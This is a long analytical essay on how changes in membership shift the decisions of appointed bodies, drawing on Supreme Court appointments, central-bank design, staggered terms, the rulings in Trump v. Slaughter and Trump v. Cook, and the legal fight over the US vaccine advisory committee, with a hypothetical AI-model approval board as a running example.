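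Balkin's boldest suggestion was that Republican presidents were better off with Roe in place. Voters who opposed abortion could support the party hoping to end Roe, while voters who favoured some abortion rights could support it for other reasons, confident that the Court would protect those rights. He therefore guessed that George W. Bush would not replace Sandra Day O'Connor, who had voted to keep Roe, with someone who would overturn it. Bush replaced her with Alito, so the electoral incentive, if it existed, did not determine his choice.

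After Dobbs, Balkin put more weight on philosophy. *Abortion and Partisan Entrenchment* (2022) attributes Roe's survival partly to luck and partly to the conservative legal movement's lack of a majority on the Court until 2018. Many earlier Republican appointees were Republicans but not members of that movement. The votes fit this account well. Of the ten Republican appointees from 1969 to 1992, seven voted for the right to abortion in Roe, Casey or both. The exceptions were William Rehnquist, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, the three whom Balkin counts as movement conservatives.

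Such an explanation can become circular if an observer uses people's votes to decide who belonged to the movement. It avoids this only if the label rests on what they wrote, joined and argued before their appointment. Balkin also calls Roe's end "almost certain" once the movement had its majority in 2018, counting Roberts. By the count above, that majority was still one vote short of ending Roe, so a group chosen for its philosophy may need more than a bare majority to change a rule.

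### When members change their minds

Bush had promised that Miers would have the same philosophy in 20 years. Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, tested the common assumption that justices' views stay the same. They used each justice's votes to place them on a left–right scale for every term since 1937, with a statistical method that allows for changes in the cases before the Court. Of the 26 justices who served at least ten terms, 22 moved significantly. Twelve moved left, seven moved right, and three moved in both directions.

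The team also compared the justices' positions with predictions from newspaper editorials at the time of nomination. The predictions were good for the first term, but by the tenth the typical error had grown by 37 per cent. Editors had rated David Souter more conservative than O'Connor or Kennedy, but he ended up close to the liberal end of the Court. If O'Connor had kept her early views, she would probably not have cast the fifth vote to uphold a law school's affirmative action programme in 2003. A companion article, *On the perils of drawing inferences about Supreme Court justices*, reports that a justice's vote on an issue such as school prayer can reverse within a decade.

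Epstein and colleagues directly challenge Balkin and Levinson, arguing that a president cannot guarantee that an appointee's views will last. Balkin and Levinson had allowed for some change in appointees' views but expected less of it. Such a change is not itself a shift caused by new members, though it can undo one.

The challenge is weaker than the headline figure suggests. On average, the editorials were related to justices' positions about as closely in the tenth term as in the first, but the scatter around that average grew. A justice's movement also matters only if it changes votes. Scalia became more conservative, but he started so far to the right that few of his votes would have differed. Rehnquist moved toward the centre after 1986, but the estimates still imply that he would never have upheld the affirmative action programme. Thomas barely moved. These are only three justices,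 but they suggest that committed appointees are a safer choice than moderate ones, even if their views do move.

The scores could also miss a shift by the whole Court, because they show how justices move relative to one another. If all nine justices moved left together, the method would attribute the change to the cases. *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices* (Farnsworth, 2007) discusses the scores' limits, with special attention to claims of this kind.

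### Appointing someone stricter than society

Presidents usually look for judges who agree with them, but there can be a reason to deliberately appoint someone who does not. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), the economist Kenneth Rogoff showed that a society can do better with a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than the society does.

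Workers and employers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If the central bank then creates more inflation than that, wages lose value and firms hire more people. A bank that wants more jobs is tempted to do this every year. Workers and employers expect this and agree on higher wages, so inflation rises without any gain in employment.

In a simplified version of the model, employment and society's loss are:

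n = π − πᵉ + u

L = (n − k)² + aπ²

Here n is employment relative to its normal level, π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation that wage setters expect. A shock, u, such as a jump in oil prices, averages zero, and only the banker sees it in time to respond. Society wants employment to be k above normal and puts weight a on avoiding inflation. The banker minimises the same loss but replaces a with a personal weight, w.

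For a given expected inflation rate πᵉ, the banker's best choice is π = (πᵉ + k − u)/(1 + w). Wage setters anticipate this and expect πᵉ = k/w, which is also average inflation. Employment is then n = uw/(1 + w), so it averages its normal level whatever the value of w. A higher w lowers average inflation, but it also makes the banker less willing to cushion shocks, so employment varies more. With a = 1, k = 2 and shocks with a standard deviation of 2, the results are as follows.

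| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Typical swing in employment | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society's) | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| Unlimited (cares only about inflation) | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The banker who shares society's priorities does worst of the four. The best weight in this example is a little above 3, and Rogoff's general result is that the ideal weight is "large, but finite". *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, a newer paper by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues including Rogoff, still finds in its model that a central bank's inability to bind itself causes a large loss compared with inflation targeting.

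A parliament might use the same reasoning for the AI board. If companies expect the board to relent once they have spent billions on a dangerous model, they will build it. Appointing members who are stricter than the parliament would discourage them. But in an emergency such as a pandemic, those members might refuse a model that the parliament would accept.

Rogoff's model of appointing a central banker applies only partly to choosing members for their philosophy. The model takes society's loss function as given and examines who should be appointed to minimize it. People who disagree about what makes a risk "unreasonable" disagree about the loss function itself, so the model cannot be used to choose between their philosophies. It also assumes that the banker's priorities are known and stable, and the record of Supreme Court justices gives some reason to doubt that an appointee's priorities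 will be.

### Is the new reading as legitimate as the old?

Defenders of a shift can reason as follows:

1. The text of the mandate leaves the question open.
2. Someone has to settle it.
3. The appointer has the authority to choose who settles it.
4. So the new members' reading is as legitimate as the old members' reading.

Ringhand (2022), in *Partisan Entrenchment and 18-year SCOTUS Terms*, accepts much of this for the Supreme Court. She thinks the Court's credibility depends partly on accountable officials choosing its members, and she sees nothing inherently wrong with parties appointing like-minded justices.

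The trouble with the first premise is that a text may be open to interpretation when it is written and much less open 50 years later. By 2022 courts had applied Roe or Casey for decades, and people had made plans that depended on them. New members inherit those decisions along with the text. The usual reply is that a settled reading can be wrong, and that new members may be the only people willing to correct it. In 1896 the Court approved racial segregation in Plessy v. Ferguson, and in 1954 an entirely different set of justices rejected it in public schools in Brown v. Board of Education. Few people now wish they had deferred to the earlier decision. The Dobbs majority likewise called Roe an error.

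This reply weakens the original argument. If Roe was an error, the text was not open on that point, and the new reading is better than the old one rather than equally legitimate. Defenders then have to show that it is better, using a method of interpretation that doesn't depend on who holds the majority. Such methods are hard to find. Balkin observes in *Why Liberals and Conservatives Flipped on Judicial Restraint* that originalism, which ties the constitution to its original meaning, began among conservatives as an argument for judicial restraint. It later became a justification for striking down laws.

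Critics of the second premise say that a body can decline to fill the gap and leave the matter to elected legislators, but declining also has consequences. Dobbs returned abortion to the states, and Bernick notes in *Vindicating Cassandra* that the decision triggered bans in 11 of them. If the AI board refuses to say what "unreasonable" means, whether models go on sale will depend on the default. Balkin also finds that American liberals and conservatives have swapped sides on judicial restraint twice in little more than a century, so its appeal seems to depend on who controls the courts. The objection does support a more modest practice, in which members settle one case at a time and leave the wider question for later.

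The third premise has the most serious problem, since a right to fill seats is different from a right to rewrite the mandate, and appointments can bypass the majority that an amendment would need. The number of seats a president fills also depends partly on luck. Jimmy Carter had no Supreme Court vacancies in four years as president, while Donald Trump had three in his first four. Ringhand points out that Trump had lost the popular vote, and that one of his appointees took a seat held open for more than a year to stop Barack Obama from filling it.

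Balkin and Levinson answer that the Court represents a majority spread over time, because a party normally has to win several elections to control it. Ringhand thinks that the recent appointments strain the link with voters but do not make the justices illegitimate. This seems a fair defence of appointers who must face voters, but it does little to justify appointments to a body whose appointer was not elected.

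Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the new members have the same right to decide as the old ones, not that their decision is good. Balkin and Levinson make a similar point about constitutional revolutions, which they think people eventually judge by whether their principles are just. Chief Justice Roger Taney has a poor reputation because he supported slavery, regardless of his legal skill. The argument also doesn't defend low politics, because a member who votes for whichever company the minister favours isn't interpreting the mandate at all.

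## Terms of office and the power to remove members

US Supreme Court justices serve for life, so nobody knows when a seat will fall vacant. Most boards instead give their members fixed terms, so whoever writes the mandate can decide roughly how long a new government must wait before its appointees form a majority.

### Time to a majority

Suppose the AI board's seven members serve seven-year terms, and one term ends each year. A government that takes office just after its predecessor filled a seat can appoint its first member a year later and its fourth, enough for a majority, after four years.

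The same reasoning works for any board with an odd number of seats, n, and terms of T years. Evenly spaced vacancies come T/n years apart, and a majority takes (n + 1)/2 of them, so:

Time to a majority = (n + 1)/2 × T/n = T(n + 1)/(2n)

| Body | Seats | Term in years | Years between vacancies | Years to a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI board | 7 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Federal Reserve Board of Governors | 7 | 14 | 2 | 8 |
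| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 5 | 7 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| US Supreme Court, if justices served 18-year terms | 9 | 18 | 2 | 10 |

These are the maximum waits. A government that takes office just before a vacancy waits through one fewer interval between vacancies, so it could name a majority of the AI board in three years. An appointer who already has allies on the board needs fewer vacancies, provided that the members who leave are opponents.

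How long new members take to become a majority depends much more on the length of terms than on the number of seats. Doubling the terms doubles the time, but on a board of 21 with seven-year terms it would take about 3.7 years, slightly less than on a board of seven with the same terms.

Staggering terms spreads out the vacancies without changing how many seats a government fills on average. If all seven terms on the AI board ended on the same day, a government in office for four years would have a 4 in 7 chance of choosing the whole board and a 3 in 7 chance of choosing nobody. With staggered terms, every four-year government would choose four members by the time it left, which is a bare majority but not the whole board. With staggered 14-year terms, it would choose only two.

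The formula also assumes that everyone serves a full term. Suppose the 14-year terms end in years 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 14. If the two members with the longest left to serve resign in year 1, the government reaches a majority in year 4 instead of year 8. If the two whose terms end soonest resign instead, the majority still comes in year 8, because the government would have filled those seats by then anyway.

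Custom can also shorten the wait for a new majority. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC, which enforces US competition and consumer law, had three Democratic members and two Republicans. He named a new chair on his first day, as the Supreme Court recounts in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The former chair, Lina Khan, followed custom and resigned a few weeks later. Republicans would have had a majority within months, once the Senate confirmed her replacement.

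### Appointers, confirmers and empty seats

Splitting appointments between two bodies slows a takeover. If the government chooses four of the AI board's seven members and a scientific academy chooses the other three, the government must fill all four of its seats to gain a majority, and the last may not fall vacant until year 7. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee similarly combines governors appointed by the president with heads of regional Reserve Banks, who are not political appointees.

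Senators have rarely used their power to reject Supreme Court nominees as strictly as theory predicts, but the need for their consent may still affect whom presidents choose. *Does Partisan Heritage Matter?* (2002), a study of votes on the interest-rate committee, found that governors nominated and confirmed by the same party preferred significantly looser monetary policy than any other members.

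Reappointment gives an appointer influence over sitting members, because a member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. James Madison relied on this in 1789 when he proposed a fixed term for the Comptroller of the Treasury. The Comptroller would depend on the president, who could dismiss him, and on the Senate, whose consent he would need for each new term. A single non-renewable term takes away this incentive, though members may then try to please a future employer instead.

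Some statutes let members stay on after their terms end until a successor takes office. This holdover rule affects who gains from a deadlock over appointments. Suppose the term of the AI board's strictest member ends, and the parliamentary committee that must confirm a successor rejects every candidate. That member keeps voting under a holdover rule, so an old majority can last well beyond the time the formula gives. An appointer who likes the sitting member can get the same result by nominating nobody.

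Without a holdover rule, a seat is empty from the end of a member's term until a replacement is appointed, and the effect depends on how the board counts votes. The seven original members of the AI board would accept risks of up to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 per cent. A release needs four votes, so an empty seat has the same effect as a vote to refuse. If the three strictest members left and nobody replaced them, the other four would all have to agree, and the board's limit would stay at 1 per cent. If the rule instead required a majority of the members in office, three of the four could approve a model, and the government would have raised the limit to 2 per cent without appointing anyone.

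### Waller's model of a staggered board

The threat of leaving seats empty is central to a model by Christopher Waller, an economist who later became a Federal Reserve governor. In *Policy Boards and Policy Smoothing* (2000), he argued that a board of political appointees can make policy much steadier than elected politicians would. An earlier version, *Appointing the Median Voter of a Policy Board* (1998), gives the details.

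Two parties disagree about a policy that can take any value from 0 to 1. Party 0 wants 0 and party 1 wants 1. Without a board, whichever party wins the presidency sets policy at its extreme. With a board, one party nominates members, the other confirms them, and the median of the three members sets policy. Members serve for three periods, one term ends each period, and nobody can remove them. If the confirming party rejects a nominee, the seat stays empty for that period. If the parties stop filling seats, the board soon has no members and the president sets policy again.

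The confirming party compares each nominee with that outcome. When an election is close, it may soon hold the presidency, so it has less reason to accept an extreme nominee. In Waller's simplest case, there is an election every period, each party's chance of winning stays constant, the two parties always share power, and neither minds risk. Policy then settles at a single value, whichever party is in office. If party 1 has a 45 per cent chance of winning each election, that value is 0.45.

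Policy moves more if elections come only every three periods. At one point in Waller's simulation, party 1 holds the presidency and policy is about 0.63. Party 0 then wins and appoints a member at 0.19. A sitting member is still the median, so policy hardly changes at first, but two more appointments bring it down to 0.41 and then 0.36. Without a board, policy would have jumped from 1 to 0. Over the simulation, the standard deviation of policy is 0.12 with a board and 0.50 without one.

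These results depend on the parties sharing power. When one party controls both nomination and confirmation, it appoints people who agree with it completely. In a simulation where one party has full control a fifth of the time, the standard deviation is 0.25, so the board removes only about half of the variation. Full control has been more common in the United States, where the same party held the presidency and the Senate in 22 of the 44 years from 1952 to 1996.

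Waller proposes longer terms and larger boards as a remedy. The formula for the time to a majority suggests that the longer terms account for most of the delay. In his larger boards, terms lengthen along with the number of seats. Adding seats without lengthening terms would slightly speed up a takeover.

### Removal at will

An appointer who can dismiss members at will does not have to wait for terms to end to gain a majority. A government could dismiss four members of the AI board and name their replacements the same day, unless another body had to confirm them. In 2025 the US health secretary used this power to replace every member of a vaccine advisory committee.

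Dismissals can create a majority even without new appointments. After Khan's resignation, the FTC had two Democrats and two Republicans. In March 2025, before the Senate had confirmed Khan's replacement, Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, leaving only the two Republicans. In June 2026 the FTC had only two members.

The FTC's statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these. He told the two commissioners that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that the Constitution let him remove them. Slaughter, one of the two, sued to challenge her removal.

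### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

Apart from its impeachment provisions, the US Constitution has no clause on who may dismiss officials. In Myers v. United States (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and it described the president's power to remove executive officers in broad terms.

Nine years later the Court made an exception for the FTC. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, two years into a seven-year term. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), the justices unanimously upheld the rule that commissioners could be removed only for cause. They called the commission's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and concluded that it used no part of the president's executive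 power. Congress then gave similar protection to members of many other agencies.

The Court began to narrow this exception in 2010. In Free Enterprise Fund, it struck down a double layer of protection against removal for members of an accounting oversight board, who could be removed only by an agency whose own members were also protected. In Seila Law (2020), it struck down protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Neither decision overruled Humphrey's Executor, so lower courts continued to apply it to commissions with several members.

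In his second term, Trump dismissed dozens of officials who could legally be removed only for cause. Members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Lower courts ordered the government to reinstate Slaughter and Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the National Labor Relations Board. The Supreme Court suspended both orders while the cases continued, so the dismissals took effect long before it ruled on whether they were legal.

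On 29 June 2026 the Court decided by six votes to three that the FTC's for-cause removal rule was unconstitutional, and it overruled whatever remained of Humphrey's Executor. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned for the majority as follows:

1. The Constitution gives executive power to one president, who needs officers to help exercise it.
2. Voters can hold the president responsible for those officers only if the president can remove them.
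3. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and all of these are executive acts.
4. The president must therefore be able to remove its commissioners at will.

Roberts also relied on the first Congress, which set up government departments in 1789 on the understanding that the president could dismiss their heads. Slaughter argued that Congress had relied for decades on Humphrey's Executor when it created agencies. Roberts replied that officials whom the president cannot remove are not free of politics, because they often become more responsive to Congress.

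Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, disputed this history. She argued that the Constitution leaves the question to Congress and the president, who had been creating agencies like the FTC for about 140 years. She accepted that accountability matters but weighed it against stability and impartiality.

She also argued that the other safeguards depend on protection from removal. The FTC's statute allows no more than three commissioners from one party, but a president can get around that limit by firing everyone from the other party. A seven-year term gives members little protection if the president can end it at any time. With enough dismissals, a president could reduce a commission to its chair.

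Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but was uneasy about the consequences. Congress had given these agencies wide powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it expected the president not to control them. Congress could grant those powers by a simple majority, but it may need enough votes to override a president's veto to take them back. The agencies' mandates are otherwise unchanged, but the president now has far more say in how their members apply them.

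The Slaughter decision may also be a shift caused by new members. The Constitution's clause on executive power has not changed since the Court decided Humphrey's Executor in 1935, and three of the six justices in the Slaughter majority are Trump's appointees. But it is harder than in Dobbs to say how earlier justices would have voted. Antonin Scalia wrote in 1988 that the Court had already discarded Humphrey's Executor, while other justices who had questioned its reasoning had left it in place.

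### Trump v. Cook and what remains open

The Court ruled the other way on the Federal Reserve that same day. In August 2025, Trump had announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs until 2038, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the justices voted five to four to uphold the governors' protection. They also held that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to respond.

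According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor to Remain in Office* (2026), courts can review a president's decision to remove a Federal Reserve governor, and the "cause" for removal must meet a "substantial threshold". Governor Lisa Cook could therefore stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer.

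The protection is weaker than the result suggests. Justice Brett Kavanaugh stressed that the Court had not decided whether Trump could lawfully remove Cook, because that depends on facts no court had yet established. According to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026), presidents can still fire governors if they establish cause more carefully.

The majority treated the Federal Reserve differently because it follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without being fully under the president's control. Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should justify different treatment, and how closely an agency must resemble those early banks. The Federal Reserve also has powers that have little to do with interest rates, such as seeking civil penalties.

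Slaughter directly covers only the FTC, but its reasoning extends well beyond it. The Congressional Research Service concluded in July 2026 that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will. The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officers or judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court from removal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority had not mentioned an exception for civil servants. Congress can still take powers away from a commission or change how many members must agree before it acts.

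### Whose choices protected tenure preserves

Members who can be dismissed at any time have a reason to please whoever holds that power, even if it is never used. The US Supreme Court gave this as a reason for protecting FTC commissioners from removal in 1935. On the AI board, a protected member could vote against a model from a company the minister favours without losing their seat.

Protection from removal doesn't stop every kind of pressure. Although presidents cannot fire Federal Reserve governors at will, Cain (2026) found in *By Loyalty and Leverage* that they have influenced the Fed by meeting its policymakers directly.

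Protected tenure also preserves the choices of whoever last appointed members, as Humphrey's case shows. According to Gorsuch, Humphrey seems to have owed his post more to party loyalty than to expertise. He had once called the FTC "an instrument of oppression", and his term would have kept him there for five more years under a president whose programme he opposed. Katz and Miran (2024) make a similar case against the Federal Reserve's long terms. They propose shorter terms and removal at will for governors, balanced by more influence for the regional Reserve Banks.

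On the AI board, a government's appointees can keep their majority for years after it loses office. Suppose a lenient government fills four seats in four years with people who would accept a 5 per cent risk, then loses an election to a party that wants a limit of 1 per cent. The next three vacancies are all in seats filled before those four, so the new government cannot break the lenient majority until its fourth year, when it may be about to leave office itself. If it could remove members at will, it could reverse the standard on its first day, but so could the government after it, and companies would have to plan for both standards.

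The case for protecting members from removal is stronger when a board judges individual companies than when it sets general policy. A minister who can fire members can use that power to help a friend or punish a critic, which has little to do with carrying out what voters chose. A newly elected government does, however, have a reasonable claim to change general policy.

Term lengths can also balance the two concerns. Waller suggested terms slightly longer than the electoral cycle, such as six years on a three-member board when elections are held every four years. By the formula, a new president would then need up to four years to name a majority, and might have to win a second election to make much use of that majority.

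## Rules requiring balance and expertise: the US vaccine committee

Term lengths determine how often an appointer can fill a seat, and other rules limit who may fill it. A party cap limits how many seats members of any one party may hold. Members of some bodies must have particular expertise, and advisory committees to the US government must be "fairly balanced".

### Party caps

Suppose the AI board may have no more than four members from one party. The four strictest of its original members, who accept risks of up to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 per cent, belong to the opposition. The other three, who accept up to 2, 3 and 5 per cent, belong to the governing party. If the government replaces the member who accepts 0.1 per cent with someone from its own party who accepts 5, the board's limit still rises from 1 to 2 per cent, but the party then holds the maximum of four seats. When the member who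 accepts 0.2 per cent leaves, the government must choose a replacement from outside the party. If the replacement accepts 1 per cent or less, the limit stays at 2 per cent instead of rising to 3.

The cap achieves nothing if the government can find an opposition member who would accept 5 per cent. In *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel examined how often US presidents manage this, using campaign donations to estimate the views of more than 500 appointees to 23 federal agencies. They found that appointees from the other party were mostly typical of that party, and more so in recent decades, as conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans became rare. Daniel Ho studied votes on the Federal Communications Commission in *Congressional Agency Control* (2007) and also concluded that party caps matter.

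Donations are a rough measure of someone's views, and bargaining with the Senate may explain part of the result. A cap on one party's seats doesn't guarantee seats for the others, so Trump could leave the FTC with only Republicans in 2025. It also helps little when disputes don't follow party lines, as in most technical work.

### Expertise and fair balance

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of committees that advise the executive branch to be fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented and the work the committee has to do. Agencies must also prevent the appointer or any special interest from inappropriately influencing a committee. Under government regulations, technical committees should include people with relevant qualifications, and agencies should search widely for candidates.

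The Act doesn't specify which points of view must be represented. On a vaccine committee, balance could mean a range of opinion among vaccine specialists or a mix of people who trust vaccines and people who don't.

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964. According to CRS's *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)*, it became a federal advisory committee in 1972. Once the CDC director adopts a recommendation from the committee, the law requires most private health plans to cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient. The committee also draws up the list of vaccines that the government buys for the Vaccines for Children programme, which serves nearly half of American children.

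The health secretary chooses up to 19 members, who serve overlapping terms of up to four years. CDC's *Amendment to the Charter of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, the version in force at the start of 2026, required them to know about immunisation practice and public health, or to have expertise in using vaccines, researching them, or assessing their safety and efficacy. At least one member had to understand consumers' views or the social side of immunisation.

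### Seventeen dismissals and three votes

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. He had promised senators that he would not alter the committee, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*. On 9 June 2025 he dismissed all 17 members, citing their financial ties to drug companies. He named the first replacements two days later and more in September and January.

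The newcomers included Robert Malone, who did early research on mRNA technology and became a prominent critic of COVID-19 vaccines, and Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management. Others were a psychiatrist, a paediatric cardiologist, a transplant surgeon and an emergency physician. Selecting members had usually taken about two years and involved a public call for candidates, letters of recommendation and review by a steering committee. Kennedy chose these members less than four months after taking office.

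The new committee soon changed three recommendations.

| Meeting | Earlier position | New committee's vote |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Any licensed flu vaccine suitable for the person's age, with or without the mercury-based preservative thimerosal | Only flu vaccines without thimerosal |
| September 2025 | Routine COVID-19 vaccination | An individual decision, made with a health care provider |
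| December 2025 | A routine hepatitis B dose for every newborn | An individual decision if the mother tests negative for the virus |

A routine recommendation makes vaccination the default unless there is a medical reason against it, whereas an individual decision, which the CDC calls "shared clinical decision-making", has no default. The CDC had used this category for only four other vaccines, and only for particular age groups and risks.

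The change in members seems to explain the hepatitis B vote, which passed eight to three. The committee had recommended the newborn dose for decades, and its stated purpose was essentially the same as before, but none of the old members took part in the vote. Kevin Ault, a former member, told CIDRAP that the new members had focused on a single study when dozens were available. If that is right, new evidence doesn't explain the change. It is less clear whether the new membership explains the COVID-19 vote, because the old committee had begun discussing a narrower, risk-based recommendation before Kennedy dismissed it.

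Some of the biggest changes bypassed the committee, so its new members cannot have caused them. In May 2025 Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. In January 2026 the CDC's acting director cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11, after President Trump asked to bring the schedule closer to those of other countries.

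### The order of 16 March 2026

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal district judge in Boston, issued a preliminary order, to last while the case continued, that suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 members and all of the new committee's votes. According to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee*, the order put the June 2024 schedule back into effect.

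In the full order, attached to the Justice Department's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), Murphy reviewed the members' credentials. He found that, on the most generous reading, only six of the 15 had meaningful experience with vaccines. Six others had none that he could find, and the remaining three had some relevant experience but not enough to count as experts. Levi, for example, had published only two papers on vaccines, both very recent, and Malone's work on mRNA was more than 30 years old.

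The plaintiffs also argued that most of the new members shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines, but Murphy based his decision mainly on expertise and procedure. He reasoned that a committee of non-experts cannot represent a balance of views among experts. He also noted that the department had published no call for candidates and had ignored its own written plan for keeping the committee balanced, without explaining why. He did not decide whether Kennedy had exercised improper influence.

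This let Murphy avoid deciding how many vaccine sceptics a balanced committee should have. But an appointer could still comply by choosing 15 well-qualified specialists who all share one philosophy.

Aaron Siri, a lawyer who supports the new members and had proposed changes to the committee's charter, argues in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the old members were so focused on promoting vaccines that the new ones brought the committee closer to balance. He also complains that government lawyers never gave Judge Murphy full evidence of the new members' experience. Murphy had little to go on except short biographies from the committee's website, and he accepted that fuller evidence might show more expertise.

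### The government's appeal

The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointments, so the January schedule and the committee's votes will stay suspended whatever the appeals court decides. It mainly argues that an appointment by itself harms nobody. Because a recommendation takes effect only if the CDC director adopts it, the government says a court should wait for that decision and review it directly. The Justice Department also warned of "judicial credentialing", in which judges across the country would examine the qualifications of every adviser somebody dislikes.

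In reply, Public Health and Administrative Law Scholars argue in a brief that the CDC director can only approve or reject what the committee proposes. If so, the members control which changes the director can make, and who they are matters legally. The Vaccines for Children statute gives the plaintiffs some of their best support because it requires the health secretary to use the list that the committee establishes.

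This argument is risky for the plaintiffs because the Act covers only committees that mainly give advice. The Supreme Court remarked in 2025 that another health panel had stopped being advisory once its recommendations became binding. The Act may not apply to ACIP if the committee has too much power, but the plaintiffs will struggle to show that its membership hurts them if it has too little. They told Murphy that the committee remains advisory because its recommendations trigger insurance coverage only when the director adopts them, and the government now quotes that statement against them.

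Three judges of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on 6 October 2026. They seemed troubled by Murphy's remedy. The Cyprus Mail reported that Chief Judge David Barron said, "It's hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address." Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* also describes the judges as puzzled by parts of the order.

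The most detailed account is *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, by Malone and Glasspool Malone, though Malone is an interested party because he is one of the 13 suspended members. According to their account, Barron pointed out that the law Murphy relied on lets a court "postpone the effective date" of an action, but these appointments had already taken effect. Judge William Kayatta asked whether the paediatricians would still be injured if the 13 members met and adopted exactly the recommendation the paediatricians wanted. Their lawyer, Andrew Pincus, said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced.

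The answer to Kayatta's question depends on what fair balance is for. The paediatricians in his example have nothing to complain about if it protects people from bad recommendations, but they were wronged before anyone voted if it gives affected groups a right to a fair hearing. Several lower courts have taken the second view. The government replies that plaintiffs need some concrete harm, beyond a right to a balanced committee, to bring a federal lawsuit. Murphy had called irreparable harm a close question.

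### A committee that cannot meet

The First Circuit had not ruled by early December 2026. The committee last met in December 2025, and without the 13 members it lacks a quorum. Jaxen, in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, reports that three meetings have been cancelled and that the next is set for 24–26 February 2027. The CDC asked for nominations for new members at the end of October.

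Each side blames the other for the delay. Murphy's order doesn't forbid Kennedy from choosing a new committee, and Siri asks why he didn't do so months ago. Government lawyer Matthew Zorn told the judges that the committee was not meeting because of concern that a court could block any new appointments too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*).

During the freeze, the old committee's recommendations from before the dismissals are back in force, but nobody can recommend a new vaccine. In August 2026 the government licensed Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for adults aged 50 and over. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* explains that private insurers don't have to cover it without a recommendation. Medicare, the public programme for older people, covers flu vaccines anyway, so people aged 50 to 64 are the most likely to have to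 pay.

### The charter changed as well

No change to its mandate affected the new committee's votes in 2025. The government rewrote the committee's charter twice in 2026.

In April, HHS renewed the committee's charter with several additions. Goodman (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s HHS rewrites rules governing key CDC vaccine committee*, reports that the committee must now look for gaps in vaccine safety research, consider the cumulative effects of childhood vaccines and review other countries' schedules. Georgetown CCF's *New ACIP Charter Signals Possible Change in Priorities for Committee* (2026) found that the charter no longer calls for about three meetings a year. The new charter also lets the secretary appoint experts in fields such as statistics, health economics and recovery from vaccine injuries. Groups critical of vaccines gained non-voting seats.

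The health department told reporters that the renewal was routine and did not signal a wider policy change. Critics saw it as an attempt to change the text to suit the committee's members. Richard Hughes, a lawyer for the paediatricians, said the emphasis on harms could "further reorient ACIP's mandate".

In May, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) withdrew the April charter renewal because officials had made an error in the timing of public notice. The old charter had therefore lapsed, and the CDC had to re-establish the committee.

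Another charter followed in June, dropping the requirement that members be vaccine experts. They must instead "collectively represent a balanced range of scientific, clinical and public health expertise", according to AONL's *HHS releases new charter for vaccine committee*. In PIDS's *New ACIP Charter Will Delay Vaccine Access* (2026), paediatric infectious disease specialists object that the charter also moves responsibility for running the committee from expert members to the CDC director. The department said the charter clarified the committee's role and preserved its longstanding mission.

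The three votes in 2025 can therefore still count as shifts caused by new members, but any decision made under the June charter will also reflect a formal amendment. The new charter drops the list of qualifications that Murphy used to judge the members' expertise. A psychiatrist or a transplant surgeon who didn't meet the old requirements could plausibly meet the new ones. The statute still requires fair balance, and Hughes says the new charter doesn't fix the problems his clients are challenging.

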